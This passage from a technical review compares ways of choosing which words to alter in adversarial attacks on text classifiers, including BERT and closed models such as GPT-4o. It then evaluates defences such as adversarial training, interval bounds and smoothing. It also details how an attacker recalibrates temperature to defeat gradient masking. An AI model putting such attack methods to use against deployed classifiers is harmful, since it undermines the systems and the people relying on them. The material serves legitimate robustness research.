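| FEAT | 97 (887) | 92 (111) | 91 (5,923) | 94 (20) |

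On reviews, the gradient shortlist cut the greedy search's queries by 71% and lowered its success rate by one point. That difference is too small to matter, because the full greedy search's success rate fell from 97% to 95% when attacks could change eight words instead of six, and allowing more changes should not make an attack less successful. On malware, the shortlist lowered the success rate by eight points. On health records, it raised the success rate by ten points, possibly because some full searches reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per attack. The full search took 482 seconds on average.

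Comparing FEAT with the random shortlist shows roughly how much the gradient contributes. FEAT's success rate was 7 points higher on reviews, 18 on network attacks and 4 on malware. The small difference on malware makes sense because all the malware features had similar effects on the classifier, so almost any shortlist would work. On health records the success rates were equal, but FEAT needed 20 queries instead of 7,108. The comparison may overstate the gradient's contribution, since the complexity formulas in the paper suggest that the random version draws its shortlist only once, while FEAT keeps updating its own.

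The attack by Lei and colleagues had the lowest success rate of the five on reviews, network attacks and malware. Bao and colleagues say this is because it doesn't reconsider earlier changes in combination with new ones, and so uses up a small budget too quickly.

The figures for reviews don't show how well these searches would work under the constraints of a realistic text attack. Bao and colleagues designed FEAT to work without rules specific to language, while TextFooler, which succeeded on 88% of the same reviews, has to find replacements with a similar meaning. The review classifier was also only 61% accurate before any attack.

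## Gradient ranking compared with deletion and random order

An attack's success rate is hard to attribute to its word ranking because most attacks also differ in their candidate replacements and constraints. Yoo and colleagues therefore compared search methods on the same classifiers with the same candidates and constraints. Gradient ranking needed few queries, but it usually succeeded no more often than ranking by masking or deleting words. In one setting it did much worse than a random order.

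### How the comparison worked

The first of the three candidate sets used each word's nearest neighbours, those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, in a version of GloVe adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. The second used HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and the third used WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. Every replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole altered text had to score at least 0.9 on a measure of similarity to the original text. The attacks could not change stop words or change any word twice.

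A ranked search goes through the words in order. For each word, it tests all the candidate replacements and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, stopping when the predicted label changes. Yoo and colleagues ordered the words by gradient norm, by the effect of deleting each word, by the effect of replacing it with an unknown-word token, and at random.

The order affects success even though the search eventually tries every word, probably because the similarity limit applies to the whole text. Each change brings the text closer to that limit, so a search that changes unhelpful words first can leave no room to change the useful ones.

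The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The last column gives results for the full greedy search, which tests every replacement at every position before each change.

| Texts and candidates | Masking | Gradient | Random | Full greedy |
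|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, GloVe | 33.2% (187) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) | 39.5% (810) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 92.3% (344) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 55.3% (232) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Short film reviews, GloVe | 17.8% (28) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) | 20.6% (35) |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% (58) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) | 78.6% (214) |
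| Short film reviews, WordNet | 55.6% (40) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) | 59.4% (69) |
| SNLI, GloVe | 19.3% (22) | 18.8% (5) | 18.3% (5) | 19.8% (7) |
| SNLI, HowNet | 85.1% (47) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) | 87.3% (77) |
| SNLI, WordNet | 47.3% (30) | 46.9% (10) | 46.2% (11) | 49.6% (19) |

With GloVe candidates on Yelp, gradient ranking matched masking while using less than a third of the queries. With HowNet candidates it fell 14.7 points behind masking, and on SNLI it was 14.2 points behind random order. Yoo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts in each of these tests, so both gaps are far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, they attacked 500 short movie reviews, so the gradient's 2-point lead over masking with GloVe candidates is a difference of ten reviews.

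They also attacked an LSTM on the two kinds of review, making 15 settings in all. They conclude that masking and deletion did as well as the gradient or better in 12 of them. Their results support this for masking, with all three exceptions on short film reviews. Deletion matched or beat the gradient in only nine settings, although in three of the other six it lost by no more than 0.3 points.

Masking beat random order in all 15 settings. The gradient beat it in 12, tied in one and lost in two.

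Success rates understate the value of a good word order, because an attack that uses a poor one can still succeed by changing more words. Yoo and colleagues compared the percentage of words changed in texts that every search method had attacked successfully. On Yelp with BERT and HowNet candidates, attacks changed 7.46% of the words with random order, 5.58% with gradient ranking, 4.73% with masking and 2.52% with the full greedy search. With GloVe candidates, gradient ranking did slightly better than masking, changing 6.16% of the words compared with 6.48%.

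### Searches that test more texts

Beam search and particle swarm optimisation had the highest success rates. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of altered texts, here 60, and repeatedly mixes each one with its best earlier version and the best text in the population. On Yelp with GloVe candidates, it succeeded on 47.2% of the reviews and needed 20,279 queries. A beam search that kept eight texts succeeded on 42.7% and needed 5,546 queries. With one extreme case excluded, the swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries on average for a success rate 1.2% higher.

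The genetic algorithm was a poor choice because it used more queries than that beam search in 11 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one.

A fourth ranking, taken from an attack called PWWS, multiplies the effect of masking a word by the largest gain that any of its replacements achieves. It needs many more queries because it has to test every replacement first. On short film reviews with BERT and HowNet candidates, however, it succeeded on 73.6% of the texts, compared with 53.6% for ranking by masking and 56.6% for ranking by gradient. Yoo and colleagues still doubt its usefulness, because the full greedy search did 2.5% better on average and needed fewer queries than PWWS in eight settings.

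They recommend a ranked search for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise.

### What the query count leaves out

The query count includes only forward runs of the classifier. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, so a gradient ranking takes about as much as three queries, whatever the length of the text. Masking needs one query per word, so the gradient saves little computation on an eight-word sentence but a great deal on a 200-word review.

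The full greedy search scales worse still, with queries that grow roughly with the square of the length.

On very short texts, ranking words by masking can use more queries than it saves. For SNLI with GloVe candidates, so few replacements passed the constraints that the full greedy search needed only 7 queries, while masking needed 22. If the attacker has only a few queries, gradient ranking and even random order do better at first than masking and deletion, which use their first queries to rank the words.

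Yoo and Qi measured time instead of queries. In the test described earlier, gradient ranking roughly halved TextFooler's running time on IMDB reviews, saving about 8.5 seconds per review. This saving is larger than the original TextFooler results would suggest. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT. Deletion ranking uses one query per word and the reviews average 215 words, so the ranking accounted for only about a fifth of the queries.

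Stricter constraints may explain the difference. If few replacements pass them, the attack has few candidates to test and ranking takes up most of the time, as it did on Yelp with GloVe candidates. Yoo and Qi give no success rates for this test, so it is unclear whether the faster version found as many adversarial examples.

The number of queries can also be a poor guide to running time. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a genetic algorithm used about 92 queries per text against a convolutional classifier of short film reviews, while A2T, the gradient-ranked attack by Yoo and Qi, used about 16. But the genetic algorithm took 66 seconds and A2T took 117, probably because A2T also runs a separate model to check sentence similarity.

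### Why other tests make random order look worse

Jin and colleagues found a much larger drop in attack success when words were chosen at random. They replaced TextFooler's deletion ranking with a random choice and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, so the attack's success rate fell from about 87% to 21%. On news topics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 80.8%.

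The two results are compatible because the tests set different limits on the attack. Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changes, so changing an unimportant word left one fewer change for the important ones. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, a random search could continue until it reached the important words, as long as the text stayed similar enough to the original. An attacker who can change only a few words therefore needs a good ranking much more than one who can change many.

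With HowNet candidates, ranking words by gradient did worse than ranking them by masking. This result does not support Jin and colleagues' claim that choosing important words is "trivial" for an attacker who can read the gradients.

### TextBugger and the re-test of embedding noise

TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, ranks words by the derivative of the predicted class's confidence. Li and colleagues do not explain how they reduce the derivative for a whole embedding to a single score. For each word in turn, the attack generates five edits:

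- insert a space
- delete a letter
- swap two neighbouring letters
- replace a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard
- replace the word with a near neighbour in the embedding space

It keeps the edit that most lowers the confidence, and gives up if the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.8.

They compared the white-box version with changing random words and with Gong and colleagues' method, which adds FGSM or DeepFool noise and then rounds the result. The table gives success rates on IMDB reviews, with the share of changed words in brackets.

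| Attack | Logistic regression | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 2.7% (10%) | 1.3% (10%) | 0.8% (10%) |
| FGSM with rounding | 41.1% (8.7%) | 36.2% (10.6%) | 31.5% (9.0%) |
| DeepFool with rounding | 30.0% (5.8%) | 23.9% (2.7%) | 26.3% (3.6%) |
| TextBugger | 95.2% (4.9%) | 90.5% (4.2%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |

The results on short film reviews and toxic comments were similar, with 24% to 35% for the two noise methods and 80% to 95% for TextBugger.

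This is further evidence that rounding is a weak way to attack text, although the rates depend on the strength of the noise. With the strongest FGSM noise they tried, Gong and colleagues changed the predicted label of nearly every film review. Only TextBugger could misspell words, so the comparison does not show that the gradient ranking caused its lead. A misspelled word usually falls outside the classifier's dictionary and gets the embedding for unknown words, so one wrong letter has much the same effect as masking the word. In separate attacks on online services, replacing whole words was one of the two edits that TextBugger used least.

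Li and colleagues' black-box attack ranks words by deletion, but they tested it on different classifiers from the white-box attack. They did not run the white-box attack with a deletion ranking, which would have isolated the gradient's contribution.

### Possible reasons for the gradient's weak results

The comparison by Yoo and colleagues makes it less likely that gradient ranking did worse than masking because its ranking was outdated. They computed every ranking once, at the start, so masking had the same disadvantage and still did better.

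Neither the gradient norm nor masking considers the available replacements. This can hurt both methods, since PWWS, which does consider them, had a success rate at least 17 points higher on short film reviews with HowNet candidates. On Yelp with the same candidates, masking reached 92.3% and PWWS 95.1%, so most of the gradient's deficit there must have another cause.

The size of the change is a more promising explanation. A gradient describes the effect of small shifts, while masking tests a large one. This fits the GloVe results, where replacements had to be close to the original and the gradient was never more than half a point behind masking. With HowNet candidates, which had no such limit, the gradient fell behind in four of five settings, by 4.4 to 16.7 points. But WordNet candidates had no such limit either, and the gap never exceeded 2.2 points. HowNet also seems to have supplied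 more usable replacements, since the full greedy search needed over twice as many queries with it as with WordNet. The data cannot separate the effect of the replacements' distance from the effect of their number.

Another possible cause is that BERT splits words into pieces, whose gradients Yoo and colleagues averaged. The LSTM doesn't split words, and on Yelp with HowNet candidates the gradient ranking trailed masking by 5.2 points on the LSTM, compared with 14.7 on BERT. On short film reviews, however, the gradient ranking beat masking by 3 points on BERT and trailed it by 4.4 points on the LSTM.

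None of this fully explains why the gradient did worse than random order on SNLI. A ranking with no useful information would only match random order, so the gradient must often have put unhelpful words first. These may have been words that the classifier was sensitive to but that had no good replacement. In a very short sentence, one wasted change can use up most of the similarity allowance. Ranking the words by predicted gain, with the same candidates, would test this.

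In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that it matters which word the gradient is computed at. They looked for single-word changes that flip a BERT classifier's label. At each position in a text, they inserted BERT's mask token in place of the original word, computed the gradient there, and used it to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word in that position. They then tested the most promising words on the classifier. When they computed the gradient at the original words instead, they found fewer successful changes in the same time.

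The better estimate takes more computation because it needs a forward and a backward pass for every position, while the ordinary gradient needs one of each for the whole text. It is still much faster than testing every word at every position, which took 720 seconds per news text.

Their attack avoids most of this work when it attacks a new text. It uses the gradients in advance to find the 50 words that flip the classifier's label on the most texts, then tries those words at different positions in the new text. By changing a single word, it succeeded on 82.7% of news texts and 93.5% of film reviews. Human judges found that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. Someone with access to the classifier could leak the list of words to people without access.

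Methods that measure the effect of more than a small shift in the input also did better in a test on Polish. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) compares ways of choosing which words to change. On one dataset, attacks on PolBERT, a Polish version of BERT, succeeded 12% of the time with what appears to be the plain gradient, 20% with Integrated Gradients, and 22% with SHAP, which estimates importance by running the model with different words removed. On some of the other datasets, all the methods did about equally badly.

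### Tests on newer classifiers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree with the early finding that the choice of words matters. But none of them changes only the ranking method, so they don't show whether ranking words by gradient works better than ranking them by deletion.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* tested gradient ranking on RoBERTa and DeBERTa-V3, two transformers newer than BERT, although its purpose was to detect attacks. In Yelp reviews where an attack on RoBERTa had changed at most six words, the 20 words with the largest gradients included over 80% of the changed words. Rankings based on attention weights found fewer. The attacks had used deletion or masking to choose words, so the result suggests that gradient ranking often selects the same words. But the test computed the gradients after the attack, when the changed words were already in the text and the label had flipped.

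Two direct comparisons of complete attacks gave opposite results. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, A2T, which ranks words by gradient, lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.24% to 59.76% with about 18 queries per text. BAE, which ranks them by deletion, lowered it to 36.49% with about 63 queries. In *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, a gradient-ranked attack had the highest success rate of five attacks, including BAE.

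The replacement candidates probably explain much of this reversal. The first study's A2T used synonyms, while the second study's version, A2T-MLM, took replacements from a masked language model, as BAE does. Such replacements fool classifiers more easily but often change the text's meaning. *WADBERT* also warns that an altered web request may no longer be valid or work as an attack.

*PivotAttack* (2026) tests how much word selection matters in an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. With 100 queries against an LSTM, choosing the target words at random lowered the attack's success rate from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

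Many robustness tests still use old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, partly because the TextAttack library has limited support for newer methods.

### Language models and transfer to closed models

An attacker cannot compute gradients for a language model that is available only through an online service. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead asks the model how confident it is in its answer. The attack deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by the change in stated confidence, and then replaces them. The paper rules out saliency scores because they require knowledge of the model's internals. Fazla and colleagues also rank words without gradients, by masking them or by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text.

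The alternative is to compute the ranking on an open model and hope that the altered text also fools the closed one. Early results were modest. Li and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool their own classifiers, then submitted them to commercial services from IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with success rates from 14.5% to 31.4%.

Even these rates may be too high. Amazon's service misclassified 24.7% of the unaltered IMDB reviews, and the success rates against it were 19.0% to 25.1%. Unless Li and colleagues excluded those misclassified reviews, the attack may have caused no additional errors there. Jin and colleagues found similarly weak transfer between their own IMDB classifiers, which still correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the texts made for another classifier.

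Later attacks try to improve on this. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) computes word importance on several open models at once, weighting each model differently, and selects the altered texts most likely to transfer. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* uses small Polish models to choose which words to alter when attacking large ones, which works significantly better than choosing words at random.

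*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) applies the approach to closed models, using a small 12-layer transformer as the stand-in. Its targets include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The attack in *From Insight to Exploit* fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B without any word ranking, so it shows that language models used as classifiers remain vulnerable but is not evidence for or against gradient ranking. All of these targets date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may resist such attacks better or worse.

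## Retraining and other defences

A developer can attack their own classifier and add the altered texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. Samanta and Mehta and Lei and colleagues each tested this form of adversarial training against their own attacks. Developers can also add noise to the embeddings or try to prove that no permitted replacement can change the label. Reported gains range from almost nothing to near-complete protection, and some disappear when the attacker adjusts the attack slightly.

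### The cost of training on altered texts

Adversarial training ideally minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $A(x)$ for the altered versions that the attack allows. Finding the inner maximum exactly would take a search through all those versions, so in practice the developer uses whatever text an attack finds.

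Generating adversarial examples for retraining is slow. At the speed Yoo and Qi measured, running TextFooler once on 20,000 film reviews would take about 96 hours. Training also changes the classifier, so the developer has to repeat the attack to find its new weaknesses. Developers of image classifiers often generate new adversarial examples for every small batch of training data. Yoo and Qi consider this impractical for text, partly because many attacks run a second neural network to check that the altered text is still similar to the original. TextFooler's second network can use up to 9 GB of a graphics processor's memory.

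### Early tests, and whether the attack was fresh

Samanta and Mehta altered reviews from the training set and retrained their classifier on them. Its accuracy rose from 32.55% to 78.46% on altered IMDB test reviews and from 74.53% to 78.00% on unaltered ones. Accuracy on altered tweets rose much less, from 50.10% to 60.07%, and accuracy on unaltered tweets fell from 63.43% to 61.68%.

They probably tested the retrained classifier on texts made to fool the old one, since they describe the retest as using "the perturbed test set". The retrained classifier was also slightly more accurate on altered reviews than on unaltered ones. A fresh attack would be unlikely to have this result, because their attack keeps editing until the label changes.

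After adversarial training, Yoo and Qi's BERT classifier correctly labelled 93.96% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier directly, it still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews, down from 85.0% before the training.

Transfer tests by Jin and colleagues showed that altered texts often fail against classifiers other than their original target. Retraining on unaltered reviews might therefore also have recovered much of the accuracy that Samanta and Mehta's classifier had lost, but they did not report such a control.

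Lei and colleagues altered a random 20% of the training texts with both stages of their attack, added them to the training set and retrained. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining.

| Task and classifier | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| News, LSTM | 93.3 → 94.5 | 16.5 → 32.7 |
| Spam, LSTM | 99.7 → 99.5 | 31.1 → 50.1 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4 → 97.3 | 30.0 → 46.7 |
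| News, convolutional | 93.1 → 93.8 | 35.4 → 40.0 |
| Spam, convolutional | 99.1 → 99.2 | 48.6 → 54.2 |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6 → 94.9 | 23.1 → 44.4 |

Their account of the experiment doesn't make clear whether they attacked the retrained classifiers afresh. The modest gains fit a fresh attack better than a retest on old texts, but aren't conclusive. If the attack was fresh, it still fooled the retrained LSTM on about 65% of the news articles that the LSTM had labelled correctly. Either way, they tested the classifiers only against the kind of attack used in the retraining.

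### A2T: an attack cheap enough for training

Yoo and Qi designed A2T for use during training. It ranks words by gradient and checks similarity with a smaller model that needs a tenth of the memory. Together, these two choices cut the running time to about a third of TextFooler's.

The training objective adds the loss on the altered text to the loss on the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, J(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\,\big].$$

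Here $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the text that the attack produces against the current classifier, and Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, which weights both losses equally. Training works as follows:

1. Train for one epoch, a full pass through the data, on unaltered texts.
2. Shuffle the data and attack the texts in turn, skipping failures, until the altered texts number 20% of the training set or the data runs out.
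3. Train for an epoch on the original and altered texts together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, attacking the updated classifier each time.

When Yoo and Qi varied the share of altered texts on IMDB from zero to 100%, the classifier was most robust at 20%.

They then ran new attacks on BERT classifiers with and without this training. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent. Only the first row uses the attack from the training.

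| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

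On IMDB, training with A2T helped against every attack, including PWWS and the particle swarm attack, which take their replacements from different sources. On short film reviews and SNLI, it barely helped against attacks other than A2T, and on Yelp, TextFooler did slightly better after the training. One likely reason is that A2T has strict limits on similarity, so the classifier never trained on the cruder replacements that the other attacks allow.

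Some of the improvement may come simply from having more training data. When Yoo and Qi added training texts made by translating existing ones into German and back, rather than by an attack, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly on three of the four datasets and fell by 0.13 points on SNLI. A variant that takes replacements from a masked language model lowered accuracy on all four, by up to 2.4 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that such replacements often change a text's meaning, so the classifier trains on labels that no longer fit.

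*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training typically targets specific attacks. For models that score texts, such as those that rank search results, it studies whether the protection carries over to other attacks.

### Noise on the embeddings

A cheaper method shifts the embeddings during training and never produces an altered text. For each training text, a few gradient steps look for the small shift $\delta$ that most raises the loss, and the classifier then trains on the shifted vectors:

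$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J(\theta, v + \delta, y)\Big].$$

This is the noise that Gong and colleagues used for their attack, but a defender has no need to round it back to words.

FreeLB++ is a strong method of this type. In tests reported in *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), it raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews under TextFooler attack from 7.7% to 44.2%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose, from 93.3% to 94.3%.

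The gains can be much smaller. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the earlier version, FreeLB, on short film reviews with the transformer DeBERTa. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.82% to 19.51%. One explanation they mention is that noise in all directions does not resemble real word changes. A method called ASCC therefore limits the shifted vector to mixtures of a word's synonyms, but in the same test its accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence.

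### Certified robustness by interval bounds

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because a better search might succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the classifier's label for a given text.

Interval bound propagation starts with a list of permitted replacements for each word. For every coordinate of the embedding, it records the lowest and highest value among the word and its replacements. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit can reach. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of listed replacements can change the label.

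These bounds are often too wide. If two units copy the same input between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method treats the units separately and gives a range from $-1$ to 1. Developers therefore train the network to keep its bounds narrow, which limits what it can learn.

In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) report that training a convolutional classifier of IMDB reviews with interval bounds raised its accuracy under PWWS from 0.6% to 75.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%. They also point out that the guarantee assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, so it does not cover a review with even one replacement from outside the defender's list.

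### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. It needs no access to the classifier's parameters, so it also works with models available only through an online service.

One version keeps $s$ randomly chosen words of an $n$-word text and masks the rest. If an attacker has replaced $d$ words, the chance that a copy shows at least one of them is

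$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s} .$$

Copies that show none of the replaced words are identical to copies of the original, so the attack can change the correct label's share of the vote by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, the label is safe if that share exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$. Suppose the text has 200 words, each copy keeps 20, and the attacker replaces five. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.41, and the correct label needs more than 91% of the vote. If each copy kept half the words, $\Delta$ would be 0.5 for a single replacement, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. The method therefore must hide most of the text, which makes classification harder. Because the developer can test only a sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

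Smoothing methods vary greatly in how well they resist actual attacks. Bouri and Saoud tested BERT classifiers of IMDB reviews against TextFooler. A smoothing method called Text-CRS kept 84.4% accuracy under attack and 91.5% on unaltered reviews, compared with 10.3% and 92.1% for the undefended classifier. Two older smoothing methods kept only 9.5% and 22.0% accuracy under attack, respectively.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to large language models. A language model first removes the less important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms instead of masks. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group.

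Both changes weaken the guarantee. It covers the shortened text, but replacing one word in the original could change which words the model keeps. Filling the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words also lets an attacker's replacement influence copies that are supposed to hide it, and the argument above relies on those copies being identical.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also appear to work because it hides the information an attack uses. Gradient masking makes the gradients tiny or misleading but leaves the adversarial examples in place, so attacks that need no gradient can still find them. The facade network described earlier is designed to do this, and deletion ranking gets around it.

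Raina and colleagues produced the effect in a DeBERTa classifier by changing only its confidence. They divided its raw scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)} .$$

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so every text keeps its label and every adversarial example still fools the classifier. Even so, a very low temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%.

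TextFooler uses no gradients, but it compares probabilities. Suppose a replacement reduces the correct class's lead in raw score from 8 to 7. At a temperature of 1, the probability falls by about 0.0006, which the attack can detect. At 0.1, the leads become 80 and 70, and the computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. Neither gradient-based nor deletion-based attacks can then identify useful replacements.

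An attacker who can read the raw scores can undo this by choosing the temperature that best fits the classifier's confidence to a set of labelled texts. They run the attack on a copy recalibrated with that temperature and submit the results to the original classifier. This returned accuracy under TextFooler to 17.82%.

Developers can create the same illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues found that rescaling gradients to a fixed length during training makes a classifier almost completely confident in every answer. With this rescaling, a form of embedding-noise training seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 58.02%. After recalibration, accuracy was 17.73%, no better than without a defence.

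They also found a smaller gain that remained after recalibration. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point.

### The strongest recent results

The highest accuracy under attack in these comparisons comes from growth bound matrices (GBM), the method that Bouri and Saoud introduced in 2025. They compute a number $M_{ij}$ that the slope of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$ can never exceed, and add the sum of these numbers to the training loss. For any shift $\delta$ of the input,

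$$\lvert F_i(v+\delta) - F_i(v) \rvert \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,\lvert \delta_j \rvert .$$

Training reduces the largest gradients that the network can produce. For an LSTM, an epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for training with interval bounds.

The table compares defences against TextFooler for BERT classifiers of IMDB reviews. DiffuseDef, from Li and colleagues, makes ten copies of BERT's final vectors with random noise added, removes the noise with a trained layer, and averages the results before classification. The constraints on the attack may differ between the two studies.

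| Defence | Study | Unaltered texts | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bouri and Saoud | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Text-CRS | Bouri and Saoud | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| GBM | Bouri and Saoud | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| None | Li and colleagues | 93.3% | 7.7% |
| FreeLB++ | Li and colleagues | 94.3% | 44.2% |
| DiffuseDef | Li and colleagues | 94.4% | 82.1% |

If GBM's 90.6% is right, TextFooler fooled the classifier on fewer than 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, and the defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. However, Bouri and Saoud describe BERT as the embedding layer in front of the network that they regularise, so the bound does not cover BERT, where changing one word can alter the vectors of all the others. The comparison also leaves out the recalibration that Raina and colleagues recommend for every robustness test. The method worked less well on S4, a different design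 that processes words in order, where accuracy under three attacks was between 42.6% and 52.6%.

Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but this figure is the LSTM's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, not the share of reviews whose label they proved safe.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. Their new bound is the old one plus a curvature term. The old bound already holds for shifts of any size, so the extra term can only loosen it, although they say the penalty gives tighter guarantees. The penalty may still help in training.

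Their largest reported gain is on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. A convolutional classifier kept 90.7% accuracy under the particle swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for GBM. But the 90.7% counts only texts the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. It correctly labels only 63.3% of unaltered texts, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about 57%.

The GBM figures are the same as in the 2025 paper and probably count all texts, since none exceeds the accuracy on unaltered text. If so, GBM did better than the new method in all 12 comparisons. If they also leave out texts that the classifier had already got wrong, the new method did better in nine of them. The new method lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.7 to 10.3 points.

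Both bounds compare texts position by position, so they cover replacements but not deletions or insertions. Samanta and Mehta's attack deletes and inserts words, and the sentence stage of Lei and colleagues' attack usually changes the number of words.

*RTD-Guard* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to detect altered texts before they reach it. It is tested only on word-level attacks, on the grounds that rewriting sentences seldom succeeds and preserves meaning poorly. This claim is hard to reconcile with the attack by Lei and colleagues, which succeeded more often when it included sentence paraphrases, or with the more recent finding that annotators often prefer a language model's rephrasing to word-by-word edits.
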